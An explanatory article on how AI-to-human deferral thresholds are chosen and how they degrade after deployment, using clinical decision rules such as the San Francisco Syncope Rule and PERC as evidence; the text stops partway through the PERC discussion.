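# How deferral thresholds for handing cases from AI to humans degrade after deployment

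## What a deferral threshold is and how it is chosen

A deferral threshold is the cut-off that determines which cases an AI system handles alone and which it hands to a person. Organisations use one where a model can take over the easy part of a workload but not all of it. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give two examples. Online platforms let an algorithm filter out content that plainly breaks the rules, and human moderators screen the rest. In hospitals, a model could sort chest X-rays so that radiologists spend their time on the ones that need their attention.

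When a case comes in, such as an image, a loan application or a patient record, a model gives it a score, usually between 0 and 1. Software compares the score with the cut-off. Depending on which side the score falls, the system either acts with no human review (a cleared case) or passes the case to a person to decide (a deferred case). The deferral rate is the share of all cases that are deferred, and coverage is the share that are cleared.

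The threshold is a single number, usually chosen using past data, and it is meaningful only in relation to the scores the model gave on those data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), describes a system that can defer as having a predictor, which produces an answer, and a rejector, which decides whether to release it. The distinction matters because the rejector can let the wrong cases through even when the predictor's average accuracy has not changed.

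### What the score measures

Systems differ in what the score represents. In risk-based deferral, the score estimates the probability that a case is serious, and the system defers every case above the cut-off. This suits triage, where clearing a case is the only decision the AI may make alone.

In confidence-based deferral, the score estimates the probability that the model's own answer is right, and the system defers when that probability is low. With two possible answers, this amounts to two cut-offs on one scale. In the version that Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) describe in *Predict Responsibly*, the model answers "no" below the lower cut-off and "yes" above the upper one, and passes everything in between to a person. If the model rates a case 97% likely to be serious, a risk-based system sends it to a person because the danger is high, whereas a confidence-based system may handle it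 alone because there is little doubt about the answer.

A system may also defer for reasons other than low confidence. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases, where the available information does not settle the answer or the model is too simple to find it, from novel cases, which look unlike anything in the training data. Broken sensors and gradual changes in the population can both produce novel cases. A cut-off on the model's confidence is a fairly natural way to catch ambiguous cases, but it catches novel ones only if the model's confidence drops on them, which may not happen. Some systems therefore add a separate filter before the predictor to measure how far each case lies from the training data.

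Learned deferral takes the human's errors into account as well as the model's. Madras and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer model that is bad at detecting melanoma without pigment. A confidence-based system would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, patients do better when the model answers. Their method, which they called learning to defer, trains the predictor and the deferral decision to reduce the errors of the whole system, including the human's. They also proved that the older approach is a special case of theirs, in which the human's expected loss is the same on every case.

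Mozannar and Sontag showed that when all errors count equally and reviews are free, the ideal rule is to defer whenever the human is at least as likely as the model to be right on that case. They also constructed an example to show why adding deferral to a finished model can fall short. The data contain two groups. The model is simple and can fit only the smaller group well, while the expert is perfect on the larger group. Training the model alone produces a boundary that probably fits neither group well. Training it jointly with the deferral rule lets it fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

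Researchers have since extended the idea to several experts and to experts who vary. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reviews the work on several experts, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses experts who vary. The basic method requires samples of the human's past decisions. The resulting system relies on an estimate of how good the humans were at the time, which becomes outdated if the humans change.

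### The cost rule

Whatever the score measures, the standard argument for choosing the cut-off compares the cost of a wrong action, c_w, with the cost of a human review, c_l (l for labour). It assumes that c_w is larger than c_l and that a correct action costs nothing. Let p be the probability that the AI's action on a given case is right.

Deferring costs c_l whatever happens. Acting costs nothing with probability p and c_w with probability 1 − p, so on average it costs (1 − p) × c_w. Deferring is therefore cheaper when

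c_l < (1 − p) × c_w, which rearranges to p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that no other threshold has a lower expected loss than the one this rule gives, provided the probabilities are accurate. The paper uses the rule as a benchmark for when language models escalate cases.

If an error costs as much as 4 reviews, the threshold is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. At p = 0.8, the expected cost of acting is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 reviews, so the AI should act. At p = 0.7, it is 1.2 reviews, so the AI should defer. If an error costs as much as 1,000 reviews, the threshold rises to 0.999. A case on which the AI is 99% likely to be right must go to a person, because acting on it costs 10 reviews on average and deferring costs one. In risk-based triage, where the AI's only action is to clear a case, the probability of being wrong is the probability that the case is serious. The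 system should therefore defer any case whose risk exceeds c_l/c_w, which is 25% if an error costs 4 reviews and 0.1% if it costs 1,000.

C. K. Chow studied this idea for character recognition in 1957. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) sets out the optimum rule for rejecting a case and the general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. Chow's rule accepts the most probable answer if its probability reaches a threshold and otherwise rejects the case, which is then handled some other way, typically by a person. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, the threshold is 1 − c, which is the formula above with losses measured in units of one error.

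The derivation assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer is instead right with probability q, deferring has an expected cost of c_l + (1 − q) × c_w, and the AI should defer when p < q − c_l/c_w. When reviews cost nothing, this reduces to the rule that Mozannar and Sontag derived. If an error costs as much as 4 reviews and the reviewer is right 90% of the time, the threshold drops from 0.75 to 0.65. If an error costs as much as 1,000 reviews and the reviewer is right 99% of the time, it drops from 0.999 to 0.989, so the AI can keep cases with up to eleven times the chance of error that the simple rule allowed. When an error costs far more than a review, the threshold depends almost entirely on the reviewer's reliability.

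The costs are also hard to estimate. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, points out that they depend on domain knowledge and on the preferences of the people involved, and that a poor estimate skews the threshold. Few hospitals, for example, could say how many X-ray readings are worth doing to avoid one missed tumour.

Operators who cannot name a cost can set the cut-off in two other ways. They can cap the selective risk, which is the error rate among the cases the model answers itself, and let the model answer as many cases as that cap allows. Or they can fix the coverage, which is the share of cases the model answers, and make the selective risk as low as possible. They might do this because they have a limited number of reviewers. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) proves that both approaches lead to the same prediction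 strategy as the cost model, a result already announced in a 2021 paper of the same title. The choice between them therefore depends mostly on which number an organisation feels able to defend.

Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, argue that an operator needs joint guarantees on the selective risk, the share of cases the system answers, and the net benefit after the cost of deferral. A system that answers almost no cases can meet a strict limit on selective risk and still be a waste of money.

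### Why the probabilities have to be calibrated

The cost rule compares a threshold with p, the true probability that the model is right, but the software has only the model's estimate of p. The rule therefore works as derived only if the estimate is calibrated, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, the model should be right in nine out of ten cases to which it gives a probability of 0.9.

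DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a model that overstates its probability of being right by a constant amount behaves exactly like an accurate model whose threshold is lower by that amount. Small calibration errors matter most where mistakes are most serious. If an error is as bad as 4 reviews, a model that overstates by 0.10 acts on cases where its real chance of being right is only 0.65. The expected loss on each of those borderline cases is 1.4 reviews instead of one, which is wasteful but tolerable. If an error is as bad as 1,000 reviews, an overstatement of just 0.005 leads the model to act on cases where its real chance is 0.994, and the expected loss on each is 6 reviews.

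Errors in a model's confidence scores are also hardest to detect when the scores are close to 1. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 past cases to which the model assigned a confidence of 0.999. If that figure is exact, the developer should expect one error, but chance alone will produce three or more in about 8% of such samples. Three errors could therefore mean that the model is wrong three times as often as stated, or they could be due to chance.

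*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule uses only which side of the threshold a probability falls on. If the threshold is 0.8, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A model can therefore be badly calibrated far from the threshold and still send every case to the right place.

Moving the threshold cannot always correct for errors in the probabilities near it. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, give an example with two overlapping classes, where the model overstates the probability of one class and understates that of the other in the overlap. A single threshold then accepts some cases it should reject and rejects others it should accept. No single value corrects both mistakes, but a separate threshold for each class does.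 When they sorted pixels from satellite-style images of farmland into five types of crop and soil, separate thresholds gave better accuracy with both of the classifiers they used, at rejection rates of up to 20%. The experiment is less convincing than the example because they tuned the thresholds on the same test pixels on which they reported accuracy, which favours whichever method has more thresholds to tune.

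Calibration also differs from ranking, which is whether the model puts riskier cases above safer ones. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that recalibration that keeps the scores in the same order corrects the stated probabilities but doesn't change which cases the system clears at any given coverage. In their tests on a standard set of small photographs, a common recalibration method made the probabilities more accurate but barely narrowed the gap between the model and an ideal ranking. Averaging five separately trained networks, which changes the order, narrowed it most.

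If an operator set the deferral threshold by the cost rule and the model's probabilities have since drifted, recalibrating them can make the threshold correct again. But neither rescaling the probabilities nor changing the threshold will separate serious cases from harmless ones if the model has begun to rank the serious ones lower.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a risk-based system receives 10,000 cases, of which 5% are serious (the prevalence). The system defers 98% of the serious cases (its sensitivity) and clears 50% of the harmless ones (its specificity). These figures give a baseline for measuring later changes.

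| | Deferred | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 490 | 10 | 500 |
| Harmless | 4,750 | 4,750 | 9,500 |
| Total | 5,240 | 4,760 | 10,000 |

The system defers 5,240 cases, a deferral rate of 52.4%, and clears 4,760, a coverage of 47.6%. Ten of the cleared cases are misses, meaning serious cases that the system should have deferred. The miss rate is the share of cleared cases that are misses, here 10 out of 4,760, or 0.21%. Medical papers usually report the share of cleared cases that are not misses, called the negative predictive value, which here is 99.79%. In triage, the only errors among cleared cases are misses, so the miss rate is also the selective risk.

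The general formula is

miss rate = (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence ÷ [(1 − sensitivity) × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)].

The miss rate depends on all three quantities, so a rate measured in one place may not hold in another, even if the model is unchanged. Clearing cases at random would give a miss rate of 5%, so the model cuts the risk among cleared cases by a factor of about 24. Reviewers find a serious case in about one of every eleven files they open.

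The cost rule gives a rough check on whether the cut-off is in the right place. Reviewing all 4,760 cleared cases would prevent 10 misses if the reviewers caught every one, or one miss per 476 reviews. If a miss costs as much as 1,000 reviews, reviewing everything would be better than clearing these cases, so the cut-off is much too lax. If a miss costs as much as 100 reviews, clearing the cases as a group saves money. Even then the cut-off could be too lax, because the miss rate is an average over all cleared cases and those closest to the cut-off are riskier. An operator who looks only at the average miss rate of 0.21% will tend to set the threshold too laxly.

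### Clinical decision rules as a comparison

Most AI deferral systems are too new to have a long record of what happens to their thresholds after people start to rely on them. Medicine has such a record for a simpler tool, the clinical decision rule, which is a short checklist or score that clinicians use to decide which patients need a test, treatment or admission. For example, a doctor examining an injured ankle might check a few spots for tenderness and see whether the patient can walk, then order an X-ray only if a spot is tender or the patient can't walk.

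These clinical rules work the same way as risk-based deferral. Researchers build the rule on past patients and choose a cut-off that catches nearly all the serious cases. Clinicians then apply it to new patients, and those below the cut-off get no further test. The comparison is fair because a patient wrongly placed below the cut-off goes home, just as a case missed by an AI system gets no review, and either mistake may be discovered late or never. Sensitivity, specificity, prevalence and miss rate also have the same definitions for a checklist as for a neural network. Other researchers have repeated the studies in new hospitals, a practice known as external validation, so there is evidence on how well a cut-off chosen in one place works in another.

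The comparison is weaker in two respects. First, people apply the rules by hand, so a clinician can misremember an item or use the rule on a patient it was never meant for. Some of the decline in a rule's performance may come from such mistakes, which software would not make. Second, the clinician has seen the patient and can order the test anyway if something looks wrong. Nobody can do this for a case that an AI system has cleared, so the record of clinical rules could make deferral thresholds look safer than they are.

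The rules also have few inputs, often fewer than ten, and a clinician can observe most of them directly. A model that reads images takes in far more values, many of which depend on the machine that produced them. A new scanner can change every pixel the model receives, but it has no effect on an input such as whether an ankle is tender. The history of clinical rules is therefore good evidence about what happens when the patients change, but much weaker evidence about changes in equipment or software.

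## What happened when clinical decision rules moved to new hospitals

Few clinical decision rules have been tested as often in new places as the San Francisco Syncope Rule. Syncope is fainting, a brief loss of consciousness followed by full recovery. Most faints are harmless, but some come from an abnormal heart rhythm, internal bleeding or a clot in the lungs, and the cause may not be apparent when the patient reaches the emergency department. Doctors therefore admit many patients they believe are at low risk. The rule's developers wanted to help doctors identify which of these patients could safely go home.

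### The San Francisco Syncope Rule

The rule classifies a patient as high risk, the equivalent of a deferred case, if any of five items is present: a history of congestive heart failure, a hematocrit (the share of blood volume made up of red cells) below 30%, an abnormal electrocardiogram (ECG), shortness of breath, or a systolic blood pressure below 90 on arrival. Patients with none of these are low risk, the equivalent of cleared cases.

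The developers built the rule at a university hospital in San Francisco from 684 visits, 79 of which led to a serious outcome within seven days. They considered 50 variables and used recursive partitioning, which repeatedly splits patients into groups by whichever variable best separates the serious cases from the rest. On the same patients, the rule had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 62%. Washington University Emergency Medicine's *Critical Review Form* (2019) classed it at that stage as not ready for clinical use, because nobody had tested it on other patients.

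The San Francisco Syncope Rule did very well in its first trial on new patients. In *Prospective Validation of the San Francisco Syncope Rule*, Quinn, McDermott and colleagues (2006) followed patients for 30 days after 791 visits to the same hospital, and counted only the serious outcomes that doctors had not found during the visit. The rule caught 52 of 53, a sensitivity of 98%, with a specificity of 56%. It missed a 54-year-old man with diabetes and badly diseased neck arteries, whose doctors attributed his faint to a brief loss of blood flow to the brain.

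With only 53 serious outcomes, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) ran from 89% to 100%, so the rule could still miss as many as one serious case in nine. Using their own judgement, the doctors had admitted 51 of the 54 patients who later had a serious outcome, so the rule's main potential benefit was sending home more patients whose condition was harmless.

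Other hospitals then tested the San Francisco Syncope Rule. Sun, Mangione and colleagues (2007), in *External Validation of the San Francisco Syncope Rule*, enrolled 477 patients in Los Angeles and found that the rule had a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 42%. The doctors there had admitted every patient who had a serious event. *Failure to validate the San Francisco Syncope Rule* (2008) reports the worst of these results. At another university hospital, the rule missed 16 of 61 serious outcomes, a sensitivity of 74%.

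The 2006 and 2008 studies both happened to score 713 cases. In San Francisco the rule cleared 371, and one was a miss. In the 2008 study it cleared about 388, and 16 were misses. The miss rate rose from 0.3% to about 4%, while the deferral rate changed little, from 48% to about 46%. The comparison is not exact because the studies counted outcomes over different periods, but a manager who tracked only how many patients the rule flagged would not have noticed the increase in misses.

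In Canada the main problem was false alarms. *External validation of the San Francisco Syncope Rule in the Canadian setting* (2010) reviewed the records of 505 visits and found a sensitivity of 90% (44 of 49) but a specificity of only 33%. Doctors at that hospital admitted 12.3% of patients who had fainted, and following the rule would have raised this to 69.5%. In San Francisco, where doctors admitted 59%, Quinn and colleagues had expected the rule to reduce admissions. Whether a rule saves work or adds a great deal of it can depend on how cautious the doctors already are. The rule would still have flagged all three Canadian patients who died after leaving the emergency department, including two whose deaths the doctors had failed to predict.

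### What a new hospital should expect

By January 2011 there were 12 studies of the rule, covering 5,316 patients. Their pooled average sensitivity was 0.87, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.79 to 0.93. A hospital considering the rule should look at the 95% prediction interval, which ran from 0.55 to 0.98, because the confidence interval applies to the average across studies and doesn't guarantee a sensitivity of at least 0.79 at any one hospital.

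The confidence interval describes how precisely the studies have pinned down the average. With enough studies it becomes very narrow, even if hospitals differ a lot from one another. The prediction interval describes where the sensitivity at one more hospital of the same general kind is likely to fall. In the usual model, each hospital has its own true sensitivity, and these are scattered around an average μ with a standard deviation τ. (The calculation uses log-odds, so that no sensitivity can exceed 100%.) If s is the standard error of the average, then approximately

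confidence interval = μ ± 1.96 × s

prediction interval = μ ± 1.96 × √(s² + τ²).

Adding studies shrinks s but not τ, which reflects real differences between hospitals. Calculated from the two published intervals, τ² makes up nearly nine-tenths of the variance in the prediction interval. Another dozen studies would therefore have made the average more precise but left the prediction for a new hospital almost as uncertain as before.

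Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients who have fainted, 100 of whom have a serious condition, and the rule's specificity is the pooled average of 0.52. The consequences are very different at the middle and at each end of the prediction interval.

| Sensitivity at this hospital | Misses | Patients cleared | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 2 | 470 | 0.4% |
| 0.87 | 13 | 481 | 2.7% |
| 0.55 | 45 | 513 | 8.8% |

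At the bottom of the range, a patient the rule clears has an 8.8% chance of a serious condition, compared with 10% for a patient picked at random, so the low-risk label is nearly useless. A hospital with sicker patients would do worse in every row. Hospitals can't determine which row they are in from the pooled result, so each has to test the rule on its own patients.

The 12 studies included the derivation study and the first validation, both from the hospital where the rule was built. The pooled average is therefore probably slightly better than the results at other hospitals that adopted the rule.

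### Why the sensitivity fell

The best-supported explanation is that hospitals defined an abnormal ECG differently. The rule relied heavily on this item. In the first validation, 45 of the 53 patients with serious outcomes had new changes on their ECG. It was also the item most open to interpretation. The developers counted any rhythm other than the normal one and any change from an earlier trace, but many patients have no earlier trace to compare. Thiruganasambandamoorthy, Stiell and colleagues (2014), in *Risk stratification of adult emergency department syncope patients*, reviewed the published studies behind syncope rules and found that each defined an abnormal ECG differently. For instance, one study classed an unusually slow but regular heartbeat as abnormal, while another classed it as normal.

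The Canadian validation comes closest to an experiment on this point. Its main analysis used only the ECG. When the researchers also counted abnormal rhythms seen on the emergency department's heart monitor, the rule caught 47 of the 49 serious outcomes instead of 44, and its sensitivity rose from 90% to 96%. The patients and outcomes were the same, so the change in which readings counted accounts for the whole difference. The rule's developers later said they had always meant monitor readings to count.

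Doctors at the same hospital can also disagree. In Los Angeles, Sun and colleagues asked a senior doctor to fill in a second form for some patients. The two doctors agreed on whether the ECG was abnormal only 75% of the time, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. For the 206 patients with two usable forms, the rule's sensitivity was 89% with the junior doctors' answers and 81% with the senior doctors'. The sample is small and the gap could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that more experienced users would have made the rule work.

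Differences in ECG definition cannot explain everything. Sun and colleagues used a broad definition, which should have raised sensitivity, but they still found lower sensitivity than was found in San Francisco. A separate pooled analysis in 2010 grouped the studies by ECG definition and other factors, and found no statistically significant explanation for the variation.

There is also direct, though less consistent, evidence that obvious cases made the rule look better than it was. The derivation study counted every serious outcome within seven days, including those that doctors had already diagnosed at the first visit. Doctors do not need a rule to predict internal bleeding that is plain on arrival, but such a case still counts as a success for the rule. Thiruganasambandamoorthy and colleagues argue that including these patients biases a rule towards recognising obvious cases, so that it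 performs badly later. In Los Angeles, 40 of the 56 serious events came to light during the first visit and 16 afterwards. The rule flagged nearly all of the 40 but only 11 of the 16, a sensitivity of 69% among the patients for whom a doctor might actually have used it.

The 69% figure has a confidence interval from 46% to 92%. Three validation studies compared the rule's performance on all patients with its performance on those who had no evident cause. Two found it did worse on the second group, and one found it did better. The San Francisco validation excluded the obvious outcomes and still reported 98%. Obvious cases can therefore inflate a sensitivity figure, but they do not explain why the rule did so much better in San Francisco than in Los Angeles on outcomes that emerged later. Developers of AI deferral systems can also overestimate sensitivity if most of the serious cases in their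 test data were immediately obvious.

Differences between patients are a plausible cause, but the evidence is patchy. It is strongest for age. The rule has no age item because its developers found that age was a poor guide to short-term risk, yet in Los Angeles most of the patients it missed were over 60. *A Narrative Review of Syncope Decision Rules* (Situ-LaCasse, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 76.5% and a specificity of 36.8% in patients over 65. That result comes from old records with many patients lost to follow-up, and the sensitivity could be anywhere from 34% to 90%, depending on what one assumes about those patients.

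There is little evidence for any explanation other than age. The 2008 study drew on a mainly African American and Hispanic population with a very high admission rate, but nobody has shown that either fact caused the misses. Sun and colleagues pointed out that their hospital resembled the one in San Francisco, which makes differences between patients a weaker explanation for their result. The pooled analysis found no relation between the share of serious cases in a study and how well the rule performed.

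A statistician would probably first blame the small number of serious outcomes at derivation, but here that explanation is mostly conjecture. With 50 candidate variables and only 79 serious outcomes, a method that searches for the best combination can easily overfit, meaning it picks up patterns that exist only by chance in those patients. An overfitted rule should do worse on any new patients, including those at the same hospital, but the San Francisco rule did not do worse there. That same-hospital test had only 53 serious outcomes, too few to settle whether the rule was overfitted.

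The numbers were small, and the confidence intervals from Los Angeles and Canada overlap the one from the first validation. Some of the apparent decline in those places may therefore be due to chance, which may also have raised the San Francisco result. Chance is a poor explanation for the 74% in the 2008 study, where the upper limit of the interval is 84%.

### Fever in children and heart disease in adults

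The syncope rule is not unusual. Chemotherapy often leaves children with very few of the white blood cells that fight bacteria, and a fever in such a child may be the first sign of a dangerous infection. Researchers have published more than 30 rules for deciding which of these children are at low risk. Santschi, Ammann and colleagues (2023), in *Outcome prediction in pediatric fever in neutropenia*, tried 11 of them on 360 episodes of fever in Swiss children. For three rules, they could not fairly compare the results with the originals. Of the other eight, six matched their original sensitivity or their original specificity, but only one matched both, and it performed poorly in absolute terms. The test was lenient because a rule passed if the difference was not statistically significant, and real differences often fail to reach significance in small samples.

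A rule developed in Switzerland had a much lower sensitivity on these Swiss children, so geography does not explain the failure. Santschi and colleagues suggest that the cause was timing. The rule was meant for use after 8 to 24 hours of hospital treatment, but they applied it when the child first arrived. This explanation is sensible, though they did not test it by applying the rule at both times. An AI system could have the same problem if a hospital started using it earlier in the patient's visit, when fewer results were available.

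Some errors in rules that estimate a probability are easier to correct. The Framingham risk rule, developed in the United States in 1998, uses age, smoking, diabetes, cholesterol and blood pressure to estimate a person's chance of developing coronary heart disease over ten years. *Research inefficiencies in external validation studies* (Ban, Abel and colleagues, 2024) found 40 studies that aimed to validate the rule in new populations. In 27 of them, the researchers concluded that the rule performed poorly but left it unchanged. They tried to update it in only four.

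Spanish researchers did something less common and recalibrated the Framingham rule to a Spanish population. Their version, REGICO, did well in several other Spanish groups and entered the country's clinical guidelines. Nobody could repair the San Francisco rule this way because it gives only a yes or a no, not a probability. Of the 40 Framingham studies, 17 reported no measure of calibration, so they would have been little help to anyone attempting a repair.

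### The Canadian Syncope Risk Score

Canadian researchers tried to build a syncope rule without the weaknesses of the earlier ones. The Canadian Syncope Risk Score has nine items, each worth from −2 to 2 points, and totals range from −3 to 11. It replaces "abnormal ECG" with three measurements that have fixed limits, such as a QRS duration (the time the main pumping chambers take to activate) above 130 milliseconds. It also uses blood pressure, a blood test for heart damage, the patient's history and the doctor's own diagnosis at the end of the visit. The developers excluded anyone whose serious condition had already been found in the emergency department.

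*Multicenter Emergency Department Validation of the Canadian Syncope Risk Score* (Thiruganasambandamoorthy, Sivilotti and colleagues, 2020) tested the score on 3,819 new patients at nine Canadian hospitals, 139 of whom had a serious outcome within 30 days. With the cut-off at −1, the score caught 97.8% of those 139 (confidence interval 93.8% to 99.6%) and had a specificity of 44.3%. Among the 1,631 patients in the lowest risk group, three had a serious outcome and none died. The average predicted risk was 3.2% and the observed risk was 3.6%. This is much stronger evidence than the San Francisco rule had at the same stage, although the score's own developers ran the study and tested it only in Canada.

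The Canadian Syncope Risk Score has performed less well abroad. A common measure of how well a score ranks patients is its AUC, the probability that it places a randomly chosen patient with a serious outcome above a randomly chosen patient without one. Random ranking would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.91 in the Canadian validation, while *International Validation of the Canadian Syncope Risk Score* (2022) reports 0.85 among 2,283 patients in eight countries. A smaller Italian study, reviewed in REBEL EM's *External Validation of the Canadian Syncope Risk Score* (2021), found 0.68, compared with 0.75 for the doctors' unaided judgement.

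The Italian result should not count too heavily against the score. The study had 345 patients, who were older and sicker than the Canadian patients, and 12% had an adverse event, compared with 3.6% in Canada. The researchers had not recorded the doctor's diagnosis in the form the score requires, so they substituted the doctor's general estimate of risk. None of the patients in the lowest risk group had a serious event.

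Reviewers disagree about how far ahead of its rivals the Canadian score is. *Canadians Win Again* (Smith, 2021) summarises a review that ranked the score clearly first among nine syncope rules, but the review predates the Italian and international studies. *Risk-stratification tools for emergency department patients with syncope* (Wakai, Sinert and colleagues, 2024) compares rules by the negative likelihood ratio, the factor by which a low-risk result multiplies the odds of a serious outcome. Lower is better, and a ratio of 1 means the result leaves the odds unchanged. The ratio ranged from 0.05 to 0.50 in five studies of the Canadian score and from 0.03 to 0.64 in twelve studies of the San Francisco rule. These ranges overlap heavily, and the reviewers rated the evidence for most syncope rules as low quality. The Canadian score has performed better so far, but it has been tested in fewer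 studies.

Machine learning has not removed the problem. *Validation of syncope short-term outcomes prediction by machine learning models* (2025) tested such models on patients from an Italian emergency department and found lower AUCs than the older scores had achieved in their own validation studies. The proposed explanations are familiar: older patients, different ECG criteria and a larger number of inputs. The comparison is rough because each score's AUC comes from a different set of patients.

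### What separates the rules that travel

No study has compared enough rules to isolate what makes a rule work well at new hospitals, so any answer rests on a handful of cases. Predicting a clear outcome seems to help. Quinn and colleagues noted that decision rules had traditionally predicted a discrete outcome, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture, whereas their own rule had to combine death, stroke, bleeding, heart rhythm problems and several other events into a single outcome. The Canadian CT Head Rule, used to decide which patients with head injuries need a scan, predicts an outcome closer to the traditional kind and kept its sensitivity in later tests.

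Using inputs that two people would record the same way probably helps too. The ECG reanalysis in Canada is good evidence for this because it changed only the definition. It also seems wise to build and test a rule on exactly the patients it will be used for, at the same point in their care, though there is less evidence for this.

Another advantage of a rule that produces a graded score is that a hospital can lower the cut-off if it finds too many misses. *Potential Impact of Using Canadian Syncope Risk Score on Emergency Department Hospitalizations* (2025) points out that doctors using the Canadian score get a risk for each range of scores and decide for themselves whom to admit. With the San Francisco rule, a hospital could only add or redefine items, which amounts to making a new rule.

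The Canadian score's most useful item, the doctor's classification of the faint as cardiac, ordinary or other, is also the hardest to use in an automated system. In the international study, this item alone achieved an AUC of 0.83, against 0.85 for the full score. The doctors had probably seen the ECG and blood results before classifying the faint, so the other items may have contributed indirectly. Even so, much of the score's accuracy at the new hospitals may have come from the judgement of the doctors who already worked there. An AI system that clears cases before any doctor has seen the patient would not have that judgement to draw on.

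## How a change in the cases changes what a fixed threshold does

Different hospitals applied the same San Francisco Syncope Rule to different kinds of cases. Any difference between the cases used to set up a system and the cases it now receives is called distribution shift. Some shifts raise the miss rate without affecting how well the model ranks cases, while others make the ranking worse.

### Three kinds of shift

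Let X be everything the model sees about a case, and Y be whether the case is serious. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) sorts shifts by which part of the relationship between X and Y changes and which part stays the same.

In label shift, the prevalence of serious cases, P(Y), changes, but serious and harmless cases each look the same as before, so P(X|Y) does not change. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on data in which a disease was rare and then used during an outbreak. Serious and harmless cases each get the same spread of scores as before, so the same proportion of each group falls on either side of the cut-off, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The miss rate still rises, because serious cases are more common.

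Label shift also makes the model's stated probabilities wrong, by an amount that anyone who knows the two prevalences can calculate. If the prevalence moves from π₀ to π₁, then for every case

new odds = old odds × [π₁/(1 − π₁)] ÷ [π₀/(1 − π₀)].

When prevalence rises from 5% to 15%, the odds go up by a factor of 3.35. A case the model scores at 10% now has a real risk of 27%. An operator whose cost rule is to defer any case with a real risk above 25% would have to lower the cut-off on the model's scores to about 9%.

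In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(X), changes, but the risk for any given set of inputs, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, a hospital might use a model built on elderly patients for younger ones, in whom the same findings still indicate the same disease. In theory, this kind of shift affects the cost rule least, because if the model's probabilities were accurate for every type of case, they still are, and the cut-off is still in the right place. The overall miss rate can still change, because the new mix may contain more of the cases that are hard to classify. The model's probabilities may also never have been accurate for types of cases that were rare in its training data.

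In concept shift, the relationship between inputs and labels, P(Y|X), changes. Guan and colleagues give the example of new clinical guidelines that assign a different label to the same findings. The differing definitions of an abnormal ECG had much the same effect on the syncope rule. The score depends only on X, so if the mix of inputs is steady, the model produces the same scores in the same proportions, and the deferral rate does not change, however many cases the model misses.

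### Two changes to the worked example

Suppose prevalence in the worked example rises from 5% to 15%, while the model's sensitivity stays at 98% and its specificity at 50%. Alternatively, suppose prevalence stays at 5% but sensitivity falls to 90%.

| | Baseline | Prevalence 15% | Sensitivity 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious cases | 500 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Deferred | 5,240 | 5,720 | 5,200 |
| Cleared | 4,760 | 4,280 | 4,800 |
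| Misses | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Miss rate | 0.21% | 0.70% | 1.04% |
| Reviews needed to prevent one miss | 476 | 143 | 96 |

The rise in prevalence is easy to notice because reviewers get 480 more files and find a serious case in about one of every four files, up from one in eleven.

The fall in sensitivity does more harm and is hard to detect. Misses rise from 10 to 50, but deferrals drop only from 5,240 to 5,200, and chance alone typically moves that count by about 50 between batches of 10,000. Reviewers find 450 serious cases instead of 490, which is also within normal variation. If a miss costs as much as 100 reviews, clearing the cases that aren't deferred used to save money but now costs slightly more than it saves.

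The arithmetic behind this is simple:

deferral rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

When only 5% of cases are serious, a fall of 8 percentage points in sensitivity lowers the deferral rate by only 0.4 points, because harmless cases make up nearly all of the traffic and largely determine the rate. If specificity also slipped from 50% to 49.6%, even that small drop would disappear, and deferrals would return to 5,238. A manager who watches only the deferral rate can therefore see no change while misses multiply by five. Something similar happened in the 2008 syncope study.

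### Prevalence and the PERC rule

The best-documented clinical example of a prevalence problem is the PERC rule (pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria). A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot in the lungs. It can kill, but testing for it also carries risks, including radiation from CT scans. Under the rule, a doctor may skip testing if the patient meets all eight criteria: age under 50, pulse below 100, blood oxygen of at least 95%, no coughing of blood, no use of oestrogen, no earlier clot, no recent major surgery or injury, and no swelling in one leg. Otherwise, the patient needs a test.

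Kline, Courtney and colleagues (2008), in *Prospective multicenter evaluation of the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria*, followed 8,138 patients at 12 American emergency departments and one in New Zealand. Doctors had ordered a test for every patient regardless of the rule, so the researchers could count the clots it would have missed. Within 45 days, 6.9% of the patients turned out to have a clot in the lungs or deep veins. The rule alone would have cleared 1,952 patients, 24 of whom had a clot, a miss rate of 1.2%. Its sensitivity was 95.7% and its specificity 25.4%. From these figures, Kline and colleagues calculated that the rule could keep the miss rate under 1% only where prevalence was below 6%, and they warned that prevalence might be too high in other countries.

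In *The pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria rule does not safely exclude pulmonary embolism*, Hugli, Righini and colleagues (2011) applied the rule to the records of 1,675 patients from six European emergency departments, 21.3% of whom had an embolism. Of the patients the rule cleared, 5.4% had an embolism (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 9.3%).

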